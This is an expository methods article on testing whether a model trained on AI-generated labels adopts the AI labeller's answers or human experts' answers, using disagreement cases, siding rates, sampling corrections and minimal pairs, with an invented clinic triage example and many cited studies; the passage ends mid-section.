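# Testing whether a model follows its AI labeller or human experts: evaluation on cases where the two disagree

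## What the test is and why overall accuracy cannot replace it

A classifier is an AI model that sorts cases into categories, such as urgent and not urgent. It learns from example cases that each come with an answer, called a label. When a task calls for professional judgement, developers often have a second AI model write the labels instead of professionals. The classifier then learns from the second model's answers but has to satisfy the professionals, who sometimes answer differently.

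To test whether a classifier follows its AI labeller or human experts, an evaluator gathers cases that both the AI labeller and a human expert have answered, discards the cases on which they agree, and counts how often the classifier gives each one's answer on the rest.

The *generator* is the AI model that wrote the training labels, and its answer to a case is the *generator label*. The *expert label* is a qualified human's answer to the same case. The *trained model* is the model being tested, which learned from generator labels. Researchers who work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) call the generator the teacher and the trained model the student.

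### Why the labels come from an AI model

AI labellers are used in place of experts mostly because professional time is expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to grade AI-written legal work, 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours making 3,069 judgements. That time was valued at $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour and that some labelling tasks take them several hours. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. The comparison is loose because a legal memo takes far more reading than a TikTok comment. But even in the TikTok study, crowd workers paid £9 an hour cost $416 for 5,000 comments, or about 8 cents each.

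Because AI labels are cheap, developers can have much more labelled data. For *Students Need More Attention* (2020), cardiology clinicians read and labelled 1,756 patient messages by hand, of which only 170 were urgent. In *OPTIC*, Santamaria-Pang, Tuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label messages to doctors at Johns Hopkins Medicine as administrative or clinical, then trained BERT, a small language model, on 33,861 of them. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes, while two clinicians labelled 300. Privacy rules are another reason to use AI labels in medicine. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, point out that hospitals cannot freely pass real patient messages to outside annotators. AI labelling is also used outside medicine. Lu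 and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, list examples from law and public policy, and *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a computer security paper, calls the practice "increasingly common".

Cost is also the reason to train a second model instead of having the generator do the job itself. Johns Hopkins receives over a million such messages a year, and BERT runs on ordinary processors.

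The test matters because AI labellers and human experts do not always agree. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists which of two AI answers was better. An AI judge made the same choice as the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Those models are old now, but Lin and colleagues found a gap with a much newer one. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their two clinicians scored 0.647 with each other, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.454 with one and 0.414 with the other.

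### Two things the trained model might learn

Suppose a generator sorts patient messages well, except that it marks calm, polite messages as not urgent even when they describe grave symptoms. A model trained on its labels could learn to apply the clinicians' standard, under which a polite message about a swollen leg after surgery is urgent. Or it could learn to predict the generator's labels, including the wrong ones. These two rules give the same output on most messages, so the model's output on those messages doesn't show which rule it learned.

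The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the same problem in a thought experiment about an AI system that answers questions about a diamond in a guarded room. The system is trained on answers from people who see only the camera picture. It could become a "direct translator", which reports what happened to the diamond, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. Both give the same answers while the camera works, and they differ only when a thief has tampered with it and the picture is wrong. The labellers here are human, but the same logic applies to an AI labeller. Only the cases that the labeller gets wrong can distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports what the labeller would say.

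Training rewards only a match with the generator label, so it does not by itself push the model towards the experts' rule. If the labels contain predictable errors, a model that predicts the labeller can score better in training than one that answers correctly, according to a comment on the Alignment Forum post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*.

How predictable the errors are matters a good deal, and a toy calculation from *LLMaAA* (2023) shows why. Take a group of similar messages with two possible answers, and let the generator give the right one with probability *p*, at random. Let *s* be the probability that the trained model puts on the right answer. The usual training loss, averaged over the group, is

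−*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*),

and it is lowest at *s* = *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the trained model puts 0.8 on the right answer, and if it always outputs the likelier answer it is right every time, although its generator was wrong one time in five. The student beats the teacher because scattered errors wash out. But run the same formula on the polite messages with grave symptoms, where the generator might be right only one time in five. The minimum is now at *s* = 0.2, and the trained model gives the wrong answer every time. More labels of the same kind won't help, since the minimum stays where it is.

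The calculation leaves out what the model knew before this training began. Large language models already know a lot about medicine and other subjects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes how a strong model with a weaker teacher may either copy the teacher's errors or draw on what it already knows about the task. Theory therefore does not settle which rule a given model has learned, and we have to test the model to find out.

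### The same accuracy from two different models

The example here and its numbers are invented, but the task is real. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) is a benchmark for urgency in patient messages. A clinic has trained a model on generator labels to sort incoming messages into urgent and not urgent. It has held out a *double-labelled sample* of 2,000 messages, each with a label from the generator and a label from one clinician. The two labels differ on 280 messages. Each of these is a *disagreement case*, and together they form the *disagreement set*.

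The clinic might have ended up with a copy model, which always gives the generator's answer, or a clinician model, which applies the clinician's standard but errs on 14% of messages. The clinician model's errors are spread evenly over the whole sample.

| Invented numbers | Copy model | Clinician model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the clinician, all 2,000 messages | 1,720 (86%) | 1,720 (86%) |
| Matches the clinician, the 1,720 messages with agreed labels | 1,720 (100%) | 1,479 (86%) |
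| Matches the clinician, the 280 disagreement cases | 0 (0%) | 241 (86%) |
| Matches the generator, all 2,000 messages | 2,000 (100%) | 1,518 (76%) |

The two models have identical accuracy against the expert, which is the usual measure, but they differ widely on the disagreement set. A model's *expert-siding rate* is the share of disagreement cases on which it gives the expert label. This rate is 0% for the copy model and 86% for the clinician model. A model's *generator-siding rate* is the share of disagreement cases on which it gives the generator label.

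An overall accuracy of 86% is compatible with any expert-siding rate from 0% to 100%. A model that matches the clinician on 1,720 of the 2,000 messages could have matched on all 1,720 messages with agreed labels and on none of the other 280. It could also have matched on all 280 messages in the disagreement set and on 1,440 of the rest. Overall accuracy guarantees that the model sometimes sides with the expert only if it is higher than the generator's own agreement with the expert, which is also 86%. At 95% accuracy, or 1,900 matches, at least 180 matches must come from the disagreement set, so the expert-siding rate is at least 64%.

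There is a fair objection here. The last row of the table does separate the two models, so why not report accuracy twice, once against each labeller? With two possible answers this works. Write *E* for the number of matches with the expert, *G* for the number of matches with the generator and *D* for the number of disagreement cases. Cases with agreed labels add equally to *E* and *G*, so they cancel, and the number of disagreement cases on which the model gives the expert label is

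(*D* + *E* − *G*) / 2.

For the clinician model, the formula gives (280 + 1,720 − 1,518) / 2 = 241, as in the table. But it needs both labels on the same messages, so the evaluator already has the disagreement set and might as well look at it directly.

A trained model can have higher overall accuracy than its AI labeller and still give the labeller's answer on most cases where the labeller and a human expert disagree. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on GPT-5.4-nano's yes/no decisions about which home-care workers to contact for a shift. A professional scheduler then judged a sample of the 880 test cases without seeing the models' answers. Weighted up to the full set, GPT-5.4-nano matched the scheduler 86.6% of the time and Qwen3-8B 88.8%. The 86.6% figure implies that GPT-5.4-nano and the scheduler disagreed on about 118 cases. Qwen3-8B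 departed from GPT-5.4-nano's recorded answer on 77 of the 880 cases, and the scheduler agreed with Qwen3-8B on 48 of those. So on the roughly 118 disagreement cases, Qwen3-8B gave the scheduler's answer about 48 times (41%) and GPT-5.4-nano's about 70 times. These are estimates from one scheduler and a weighted sample.

Accuracy can also mislead when the answer key comes from the generator. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues report a headline result of 88.85% for BERT on a test set labelled by GPT-4, so the figure measures how well BERT reproduces GPT-4. Physicians reviewed GPT-4's answers on about 2,000 other messages and found them 99% accurate. This is reassuring about GPT-4, but it leaves only about 20 disagreement cases, too few to show much about BERT. Apartsin and Aperstein find that most of the studies in their survey likewise test on held-out synthetic data. *Scalable Stewardship of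 an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a bad key can distort results. It audited a set of medical calculation problems whose answers came partly from an AI model. On 50 problems that physicians checked, the original answers matched the physicians' only 20% of the time, and scoring against the original key made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

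### What an answer on a disagreement case implies

When a task has two possible answers and the two labellers disagree, the trained model's answer must match one of them. Its rates of agreement with the two labellers on these cases therefore add up to 100%, provided it gives a usable answer every time. In Wang's comparison, Qwen3-8B gave no usable answer on 203 of the 880 cases before it was trained on the task. An evaluator has to count such failures separately.

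A model can also side with a labeller without following it. The clinician model in the example has no information about the generator, yet it gives the generator's label on 39 of the 280 disagreement cases. The question has only two answers, so whenever the model disagrees with the clinician, it matches the generator. Random guessing would match the generator on about half of these cases.

When a task has three or more possible answers, a model can side with neither labeller. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels for whether a passage in a company's accounts meets a given accounting rule: "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable". If the AI labeller answers "complied" and an accountant answers "not complied", a trained model may still answer "not applicable". The rates at which the model sides with each labeller can then add up to less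 than 100%, so an evaluator has to report both.

A high expert-siding rate proves that the model absorbed the experts' standard, and a low one proves that it absorbed the generator's, only if three assumptions hold. First, the expert label must be the right answer, and experts make mistakes too. Second, the disagreement cases must be representative of the cases that matter in use. Third, training must have caused the model's answer, which is false if the model would have given it anyway.

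The evaluator checks these assumptions along the way, and the work goes in this order:

1. Collect a double-labelled sample and pick out the disagreement cases.
2. If there are too few, or they are all of one kind, build more.
3. Have further experts review the cases to see which label is right.
4. Decide what to do with the cases on which the experts cannot agree among themselves.
5. Run the trained model on the disagreement set and compute both siding rates.
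6. Run a *comparison model* on the same cases. This is a model that differs from the trained model in one respect, such as its training labels, so that a difference in siding rates can be put down to that respect.

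## Finding cases where the two labels differ

Collecting disagreement cases takes many expert labels, because the AI labeller and the expert usually agree, and nobody can identify a disagreement until the expert has labelled the case.

### Collecting the double-labelled sample

Before any training, the invented clinic picks patients at random and reserves all their messages for the test. If it picked individual messages instead, a patient who wrote twice about the same swollen leg could have one message in the training data and the other in the test. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested AI labellers on transcripts of maths tutoring and split them by whole session, with 110 sessions for the test and 165 for development. The reserved messages also have to stay out of the generator's prompt, which often includes worked examples.

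Public benchmarks are rarely a good source of cases where the two labels differ. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* filtered its test cases several times, keeping pairs of patients for whom the clinician's response made clear who was more urgent. This makes scoring less ambiguous, but it removes the close calls, where an AI labeller and a clinician are most likely to differ. AI models also extracted some of the labels from experts' replies, so an "expert label" may contain an AI model's mistake.

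The clinic then records the exact model version, prompt and settings that produced the training labels, and uses the same ones to label the reserved messages. The prompt alone can make a large difference. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) had 23 models sort 20 referral letters into five levels of urgency, once with a short prompt and once with a long one that spelled out the rules. The long prompt cut the variance in accuracy between models to about a fifth of what it was with the short one, because the weaker models caught up. If the prompt changes, the generator's disagreements with clinicians may not be the ones that the trained model learned from. Providers also retire old model versions, so it is safest to label the reserved and training messages in the same batch.

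A language model can answer the same message differently on different runs, so the clinic runs the generator several times on each message. Roberts used three runs and counted unanimous answers separately from two-to-one splits. With only three runs, an unstable label can look stable. If a generator labels a message urgent 70% of the time, three runs will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), while ten runs will all agree about 3% of the time. The evaluator takes the majority answer as the generator label and scores the unstable cases separately, because disagreeing with an answer the generator gives only 60% of the time is weak evidence that a trained model departs from the generator.

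Running the generator more times does not make its answer more likely to be right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated an AI labeller whose repeated judgements of a case were correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, 95% intervals calculated as if the runs were independent contained the true error rate at most 2% of the time.

The clinicians label the same messages without seeing the generator's answer. An expert who sees a plausible answer first may go along with it, and each disagreement lost in this way makes the generator look better than it is. In Roberts's study, four rheumatologists could not see one another's choices or the models'. Roberts and colleagues also shuffled the cases and hid the reason for choosing each one.

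Both labellers should also have the same information. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 emergency cases. The physicians saw the patients in person, while the models had only the written records, which sometimes lacked vital signs. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from missing information, and those cases can't be used to tell whose standard a trained model has learned.

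### Why the cases must be new to the trained model

Suppose the generator marked a polite message about chest pain as not urgent, and the clinic trained its model on that label. If the trained model now calls the same message not urgent, it may have memorised the label, so its answer doesn't show what it would do with a new polite message about chest pain. To reproduce the generator's mistake on a held-out message, whose label it never saw in training, the model needs a general rule that leads to the mistake, such as treating a calm tone as a sign that nothing is wrong.

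The distinction between training messages and new ones matters most when the generator's errors are scattered. As the earlier calculation showed, a model doesn't repeat such errors on new messages. But a large enough model, trained for long enough, can memorize them and reproduce them on the training messages. An evaluator who tested on those messages would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the generator's rule, when it had only memorized individual labels.

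Training messages can still be used to check for memorisation. Suppose the trained model gives the generator label on 90% of the disagreement cases from its training data and on 55% of the held-out ones (invented numbers). If the clinic drew both groups in the same way, the 35-point gap suggests that the model memorised labels, and only the 55% is relevant to future patients. Even the 55% may include mistakes that the model would have made before training, so the comparison model is used to check for these.

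### How often AI and expert labels differ

The rate of disagreement determines how many labels the clinic has to pay for, and it varies widely between tasks. The 68% and 64% agreement rates cited earlier come from Szymanski and colleagues, who recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists and used 25 questions in each field. Choosing between two answers at random would give 50% agreement, so the AI judge was closer to chance than the raw figures suggest. Agreement also depended on whether the answers were judged on overall quality or on something narrower, such as accuracy or personalisation.

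Newer models often differ from experts as well.

| Study | Task | Possible labels | Cases | AI label differs from expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | Better of two answers, dietetics | 2 | 25 questions | 32% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Better of two answers, mental health | 2 | 25 questions | 36% |
| Nedos and colleagues | Urgency of emergency patients | 5 | 39,375 | 38% (best model) |
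| Roberts | Urgency of rheumatology referrals | 5 | 20 | 10% (best models) |
| He and colleagues | What a maths tutor is doing | 30 | 4,032 | 35% to 48% (six models combined) |

The 10% in the rheumatology study is probably too favourable, because it comes from the best of 23 models on 20 letters, and the experts accepted either of two neighbouring categories for eight of those letters. The range for the tutoring study comes from giving the same six models different versions of the labelling instructions.

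Some of the differences follow a pattern. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared six medical experts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as graders of open exam answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.649. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important errors, while AI judges relied more on word overlap with the reference answer. A model trained on the AI grades could therefore learn to reward overlap.

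The disagreement rate can be tiny on an easy task, as with the Johns Hopkins messages, where physicians found GPT-4's labels 99% accurate. The clinic should therefore run a pilot before it sets its budget. If the two labels differ on 28 of 200 pilot messages, the estimated rate is 14%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 19%. That interval is wide, but it is precise enough to show whether the test is feasible.

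### How many cases to label

The relevant size is the number of *upheld* cases, the disagreement cases on which further experts back the first clinician. In the invented sample of 2,000 messages, 280 are disagreement cases. Suppose 170 of them, or 8.5% of the sample, are upheld.

If the trained model gives the expert label on a share *p* of *n* such cases, the 95% interval around that share reaches about

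1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

in each direction. For *n* = 170 this is 7 points when *p* is near 30% or 70%, and 7.5 points at the worst value, 50%. An observed rate of 50% is thus compatible with anything from 42.5% to 57.5%. This is enough to tell the copy model from the clinician model, but not to tell a model that sides with clinicians 50% of the time from one that does so 55% of the time.

The clinic needs about 385 upheld cases for an interval of plus or minus 5 points. If 8.5% of messages yield an upheld case, that requires about 4,500 double-labelled messages. Clinicians would label more than 4,100 messages that aren't used in the score.

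The formula assumes that the clinic fixed the sample size in advance. Watching the result as labels come in and stopping once the interval looks narrow enough breaks that assumption. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid under this kind of monitoring. Without such a method, the clinic should set the sample size before labelling starts and not change it.

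### Searching for disagreements

A clinic that cannot afford 4,500 labels can send its clinicians more of the messages on which the two labels are likely to differ. A difference is more likely when several AI models label a message differently, when the generator's answer changes between runs, or when the generator gives its own answer a low probability.

He and colleagues measured disagreement between models with a score based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the votes are:

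*D* = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>c</sub> / log₂ *n*,

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the *n* models that chose label *c*. A unanimous vote scores 0, and a vote in which every model picks a different label scores 1. If six models sort a message into urgent and not urgent, a five-to-one split scores 0.25 and an even split 0.39, which is the maximum with two labels. The six models came from six companies, because models from the same company gave more similar answers.

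The score picked out hard cases. When the models used the experts' first draft of the labelling instructions, their combined answers had an F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.295 on the ten labels with the most disagreement and 0.660 on the ten with the least. Two experts labelled and explained 120 of the hard cases, spending about three hours each, and an AI model used their work to rewrite the instructions. Accuracy on separate test cases rose from 53.4% to 64.9%, compared with 57.8% for the instructions that the experts had refined themselves over six months.

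In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 clinic messages, the two labels differ on 1,400. The search flags 2,000 messages, which include 980 of these disagreements. The other 420 are among the 8,000 unflagged messages. If clinicians label 600 flagged and 600 unflagged messages at random, they can expect to find about 294 disagreements among the flagged messages and 31 among the unflagged ones, or about 325 in all. If they instead labelled 1,200 messages chosen at random from the whole pool, they could expect to find about 168.

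Flagged messages are heavily over-represented in these 325 cases. The usual correction is to weight each case in proportion to the number of cases it stands for. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives each labelled case a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that it was selected for labelling. A flagged message had a probability of 600/2,000, so its weight is 3.33. An unflagged one had a probability of 600/8,000, so its weight is 13.3. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of weight to check an AI labeller's error rates.

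The correction can change the answer noticeably. Suppose the trained model sides with the clinician on 60% of the flagged disagreements and 20% of the unflagged ones. A plain count over the 325 cases puts the overall rate at 56%, while the weighted rate is 48%, which is the true figure for the pool.

However, a few cases with large weights make the weighted estimate noisy. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

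| How the clinic spends 1,200 labels (invented numbers) | Disagreements found | Weights | Worth in equally weighted cases | 95% interval at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 168 | Equal | 168 | ±7.6 points |
| 600 flagged, 600 unflagged | 325 | 3.33 and 13.3 | 221 | ±6.6 points |
| 1,000 flagged, 200 unflagged | 500 | 2 and 40 | 104 | ±9.6 points |

The search nearly doubles the number of disagreements found but makes the estimate only modestly more precise. Searching too aggressively finds three times as many disagreements as random sampling but gives a worse estimate. The extra cases are still useful for studying what kinds of message the two labellers disagree about.

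Clinicians also need to label some of the unflagged messages. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that one such correction method requires the probability of human labelling to be known and not too close to zero. If clinicians see only flagged messages, the other 420 disagreements have no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

### How the search misleads

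Disagreement between models reveals an error only if some of the models avoid it. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had three recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts independently and settled their 29 disputes without seeing the models' answers. Kappa was between 0.755 and 0.781 for pairs of models, but only between 0.524 and 0.597 for each model against the researchers' final labels. A majority vote of the three models did no better, at 0.568. The excerpts over-represent categories that were hard to tell apart, so these figures do not describe tutoring in general.

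The models mostly made the same mistake of diagnosing a gap in the student's understanding. In one excerpt, the recording cut out before the student finished. The researchers decided that no diagnosis was possible, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A search for cases where the models disagreed with each other would have missed this excerpt.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A larger panel of models can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. So for about five in six of the best model's errors,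 another model had the right answer. Flagging every question on which any model disagrees would catch those errors, but it would also flag many questions that the best model got right.

The search may also flag messages that are ambiguous rather than mislabelled. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran 13 models on classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on texts that also divided the three human coders. Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find ambiguous texts, but the clinic is looking for messages on which clinicians agree and the generator is wrong. Reviewers may uphold fewer of the flagged disagreements as a result.

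Searching by model disagreement therefore tends to find ambiguous messages and miss confident mistakes that many models share. In the running example, if a polite tone leads every model in the panel to the same wrong label, polite messages with serious symptoms stay unflagged. These are also the errors that the trained model is most likely to have learned, because they follow a pattern. This is a good reason to use half of the labels on unflagged messages, even though they yield few disagreements.

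Picking cases by hand is worse, because no one can work out the selection probabilities afterwards. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, ran a comparison on hand-picked cases but declined to use it as evidence. They had used AI models to label job tasks by how much AI could speed them up. Three other AI models and four people then judged tasks where the new label differed from an older benchmark's, seeing the two labels in random order without knowing which was which. But the researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to relate to and on which their own label had a visible advantage, so the judges were bound to favour it even without knowing its source.

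The exercise had two other faults. The researchers replaced the older benchmark's GPT-4 labels for individual tasks with a rounded average over occupations, which had a correlation of only 0.63 with the task labels. The AI judges were of the same generation as the models that produced the new labels and might have judged tasks the same way. Mouchel and colleagues say that a sound comparison would sample disputed tasks at random, use GPT-4's actual labels, show each pair in both orders and use annotators who know the occupations.

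The clinic could make the same mistake by keeping only the messages on which the generator is obviously wrong. The trained model may well get many of those right, which would overstate how often it sides with the experts.

### Reusing the set

A disagreement set becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose the clinic trains 20 versions of its model, each with a true expert-siding rate of 50%. On 170 cases, the standard deviation of a score is 3.8 points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, so the top-scoring version would score about 57% without being any better than the rest. Versions of one model tend to err on the same messages, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the top score would still be biased upward.

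Cohn and colleagues dealt with this by checking each revision of their instructions and prompt on newly drawn cases, rather than on the cases that had led to the revision. They made about ten revisions, and none of the 330 cases reserved for this work appeared among the 100 in the final comparison.

Developers can also make a test set less reliable without using it to choose between models. If the clinic reads the disagreement cases and rewrites the generator's prompt to fix them, the next round of training labels will reflect the clinicians' answers to those messages. The trained model may then do well on those messages without improving on similar ones that the clinic did not study.

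The simplest protection is to split the set at random, use one half for everyday decisions and keep the other for a single final measurement. Splitting the 385 upheld cases widens the interval from 5 points either side to about 7 for each half. To return to 5 points on the final half, the clinic would have to double its sample to about 9,000 messages.

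## Building cases where the two labels differ

A sample of real messages may contain too few examples of a particular kind of disagreement. Suppose the patient's tone misled the generator in 15 of the clinic's 170 upheld cases (an invented number, like all the clinic's figures). A siding rate measured on 15 cases has a 95% interval of about ±25 percentage points, so the clinic can't tell whether its model picked up the generator's mistake about tone.

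More messages would narrow the interval, but real messages differ in many ways at once. A calm message about a swollen leg may be short, come from an older patient and leave out when the swelling started. If the trained model marks it as not urgent, as the generator did, any of these features could be the reason.

An evaluator can get around both problems by writing cases instead of finding them:

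1. Describe what the generator does differently from the experts.
2. Write pairs of cases that differ only in the feature that misleads the generator.
3. Confirm that the generator and the experts really give different labels.
4. Add pairs on which they agree, as a check.

Two cases that differ in a single feature form a *minimal pair*.

### Describing the generator's habit

A useful description links the generator's label to something a writer can put into a case or leave out. For example, "The generator marks a message as urgent when the patient sounds alarmed" is specific enough to write from, while "The generator is over-cautious" is too vague.

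In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B, a large language model, compare pairs of worked solutions to maths problems. The model had to decide whether one solution was better, both were equally good or both were equally bad. Three graduate students in computer science judged 100 of these pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. At least two students agreed on 95 pairs, and the model matched that majority on 62 of them.

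The model called 40 of the 100 pairs a tie, while the students called between 41 and 53 a tie. Where the labels differed and both solutions were right, the model tended to choose the shorter or tidier one, while people saw no real difference. When both were wrong, it tended to choose the one whose final number was closer to the right answer, even if its reasoning was unsound. An evaluator could build cases from either tendency, for example by writing two correct solutions that differ only in a redundant checking step.

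However, the students' guidelines had a rule for ties that the model's prompt lacked. Students were to call two solutions equally good if both reached the right answer without a clear flaw, and equally bad if both failed. The four verdicts and the criteria were otherwise the same. Part of the model's apparent habit may therefore come from the prompt, and adding the rule might remove it. The model was also sometimes right where a student was wrong. In a few pairs, a software error had garbled the field that displayed the final answer, which misled some of the students, but the model usually read the answer from the solution itself.

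The clinic looks for habits in the half of its disagreement set that it uses for everyday decisions, and leaves the final half unread. Many of the messages the generator wrongly marked as urgent sound alarmed, but alarmed messages may be just as common among the ones it got right. So the clinic takes every message in that half of its sample that clinicians marked as not urgent, and finds that the generator called 30% of the alarmed ones urgent but only 4% of the calm ones. The generator treats alarmed wording as a sign of urgency, which also explains its mistakes on calm messages with grave symptoms.

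### Writing the pairs

The clinic writes one pair about a serious problem and one about a minor problem. Within each pair, the medical facts stay the same word for word and only the tone changes.

| Invented message | Clinicians | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Hello. I had a knee replacement two weeks ago. Since yesterday my left calf has been swollen, warm and sore. Is there anything I should do? Many thanks. | Urgent | Not urgent |
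| PLEASE HELP!! I had a knee replacement two weeks ago. Since yesterday my left calf has been swollen, warm and sore. What do I do?? I'm so scared!! | Urgent | Urgent |
| Hello. My hay fever tablets run out in ten days. Could you renew the prescription? Many thanks. | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| PLEASE HELP!! My hay fever tablets run out in ten days. Can you renew the prescription?? I'm so scared!! | Not urgent | Urgent |

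A swollen calf after surgery may mean a blood clot, so clinicians want to see the patient quickly, however calm or alarmed the message sounds. The two labellers disagree on the calm message about the calf and the alarmed message about hay fever, and agree on the other two.

If the trained model labels the calf message urgent when the wording is alarmed and not urgent when it is calm, the wording must have changed the model's answer. A single found message cannot show this because it has no second version for comparison.

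The clinic needs both pairs because a model may lean towards one answer. A model that calls everything urgent gives the clinicians' answer on every calm message about a serious problem, so it would seem to follow the experts perfectly if the clinic tested only those messages. But it gives the generator's answer on the alarmed hay fever message, so it sides with the experts in 50% of cases over both kinds of conflict. Its mistake on the calm hay fever message, which both labellers call not urgent, shows that it leans towards "urgent".

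Such a lean is realistic. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four language models whether patients could look after themselves at home and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The models almost always recommended a medical resource and almost never recommended self-care, which human readers recommended far more often.

The same study shows how to produce pairs in bulk. It used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite patient messages according to short instructions. One instruction was to use uncertain language, with hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe". Another was to use colourful language, with exclamations and intensifiers such as "really" and "very". These instructions are easy to reuse, but they can also change the medical content. "Very sore" describes a worse symptom than "sore", and "I think my calf may be swollen"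 is weaker evidence of a clot than "my calf is swollen". It is safer to put the tone in separate sentences around the medical facts, as in the table, and to have a person compare the two versions.

Evaluators should also avoid having an AI model write whole cases if they can. When Gourabathina and colleagues turned case descriptions into AI-written conversations or summaries, human readers recommended less care than for the originals, and they agreed with one another less on the summaries. The models' recommendations did not shift in this way. A clinic that used AI-written summaries might therefore make the two labels differ for reasons unrelated to tone.

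The last pairs to write are controls, which change the text just as much but keep the tone the same. The clinic might change the greeting, the order of the sentences and the day of the week. If the trained model changes its answer on 20% of the tone pairs and 18% of the controls, it is sensitive to rewording in general, and there is little evidence that it learned the generator's habit. If the figures are 60% and 3%, tone is the likely cause.

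### Confirming that the labellers split

A writer can only guess that clinicians will ignore the tone. Fear can be medical evidence, since a sudden sense of doom sometimes accompanies a clot in the lung. So the clinic sends every version to clinicians, but no clinician sees two versions of the same message, because they could then guess the purpose. The clinic also runs the generator on every version with the original prompt.

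Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, ran this kind of check on a task very close to the clinic's. GPT-4o rewrote patient cases to change the patient's gender or tone. Ten physicians and five language models decided what care each patient needed, with three physicians reading each case. The researchers then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the rewrite did not change the physicians' majority answer.

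| Change in accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points | Whether the patient needs an in-person visit | Average of three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −13.0 |

Much of the physicians' stability comes from the selection, since the researchers kept only the cases where the majority's answer didn't change. The table is therefore not a fair comparison of physicians and models, but it does show that rewrites which leave the experts' verdict unchanged can still change a model's answer. An evaluator needs rewrites like these to build pairs. None of the five models is current, so a newer generator might react less. The researchers also point out that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict doesn't prove that the two versions are medically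 equivalent. A physician might find one version somewhat more worrying and still give the same answer.

Some pairs will fail the check. The invented clinic writes 100 pairs about serious problems and 100 about minor ones, and three clinicians read each of the 400 messages. The clinic keeps a pair only if the clinicians give the same answer to both versions and the generator does not. Suppose 133 pairs pass. Each contains one message on which the labellers disagree, so the clinic gets 133 cases about tone from 1,200 readings, compared with 15 from the 2,000 sampled messages. The 95% interval is now about 8.5 points in each direction.

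The yield depends on how well the readers agree. *The MedPerturb Dataset* used 36 medical students as its human readers, and their agreement was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. With agreement this low, many pairs would fail.

The clinic must decide which pairs to keep without looking at the trained model's answers. Dropping pairs because the model gave a surprising answer would bias the test toward the expected result.

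### Using a second model to choose the cases

An evaluator can build minimal pairs only for a habit that someone has already noticed. Otherwise, the evaluator can look for cases on which two models confidently disagree, and then ask people which model is right.

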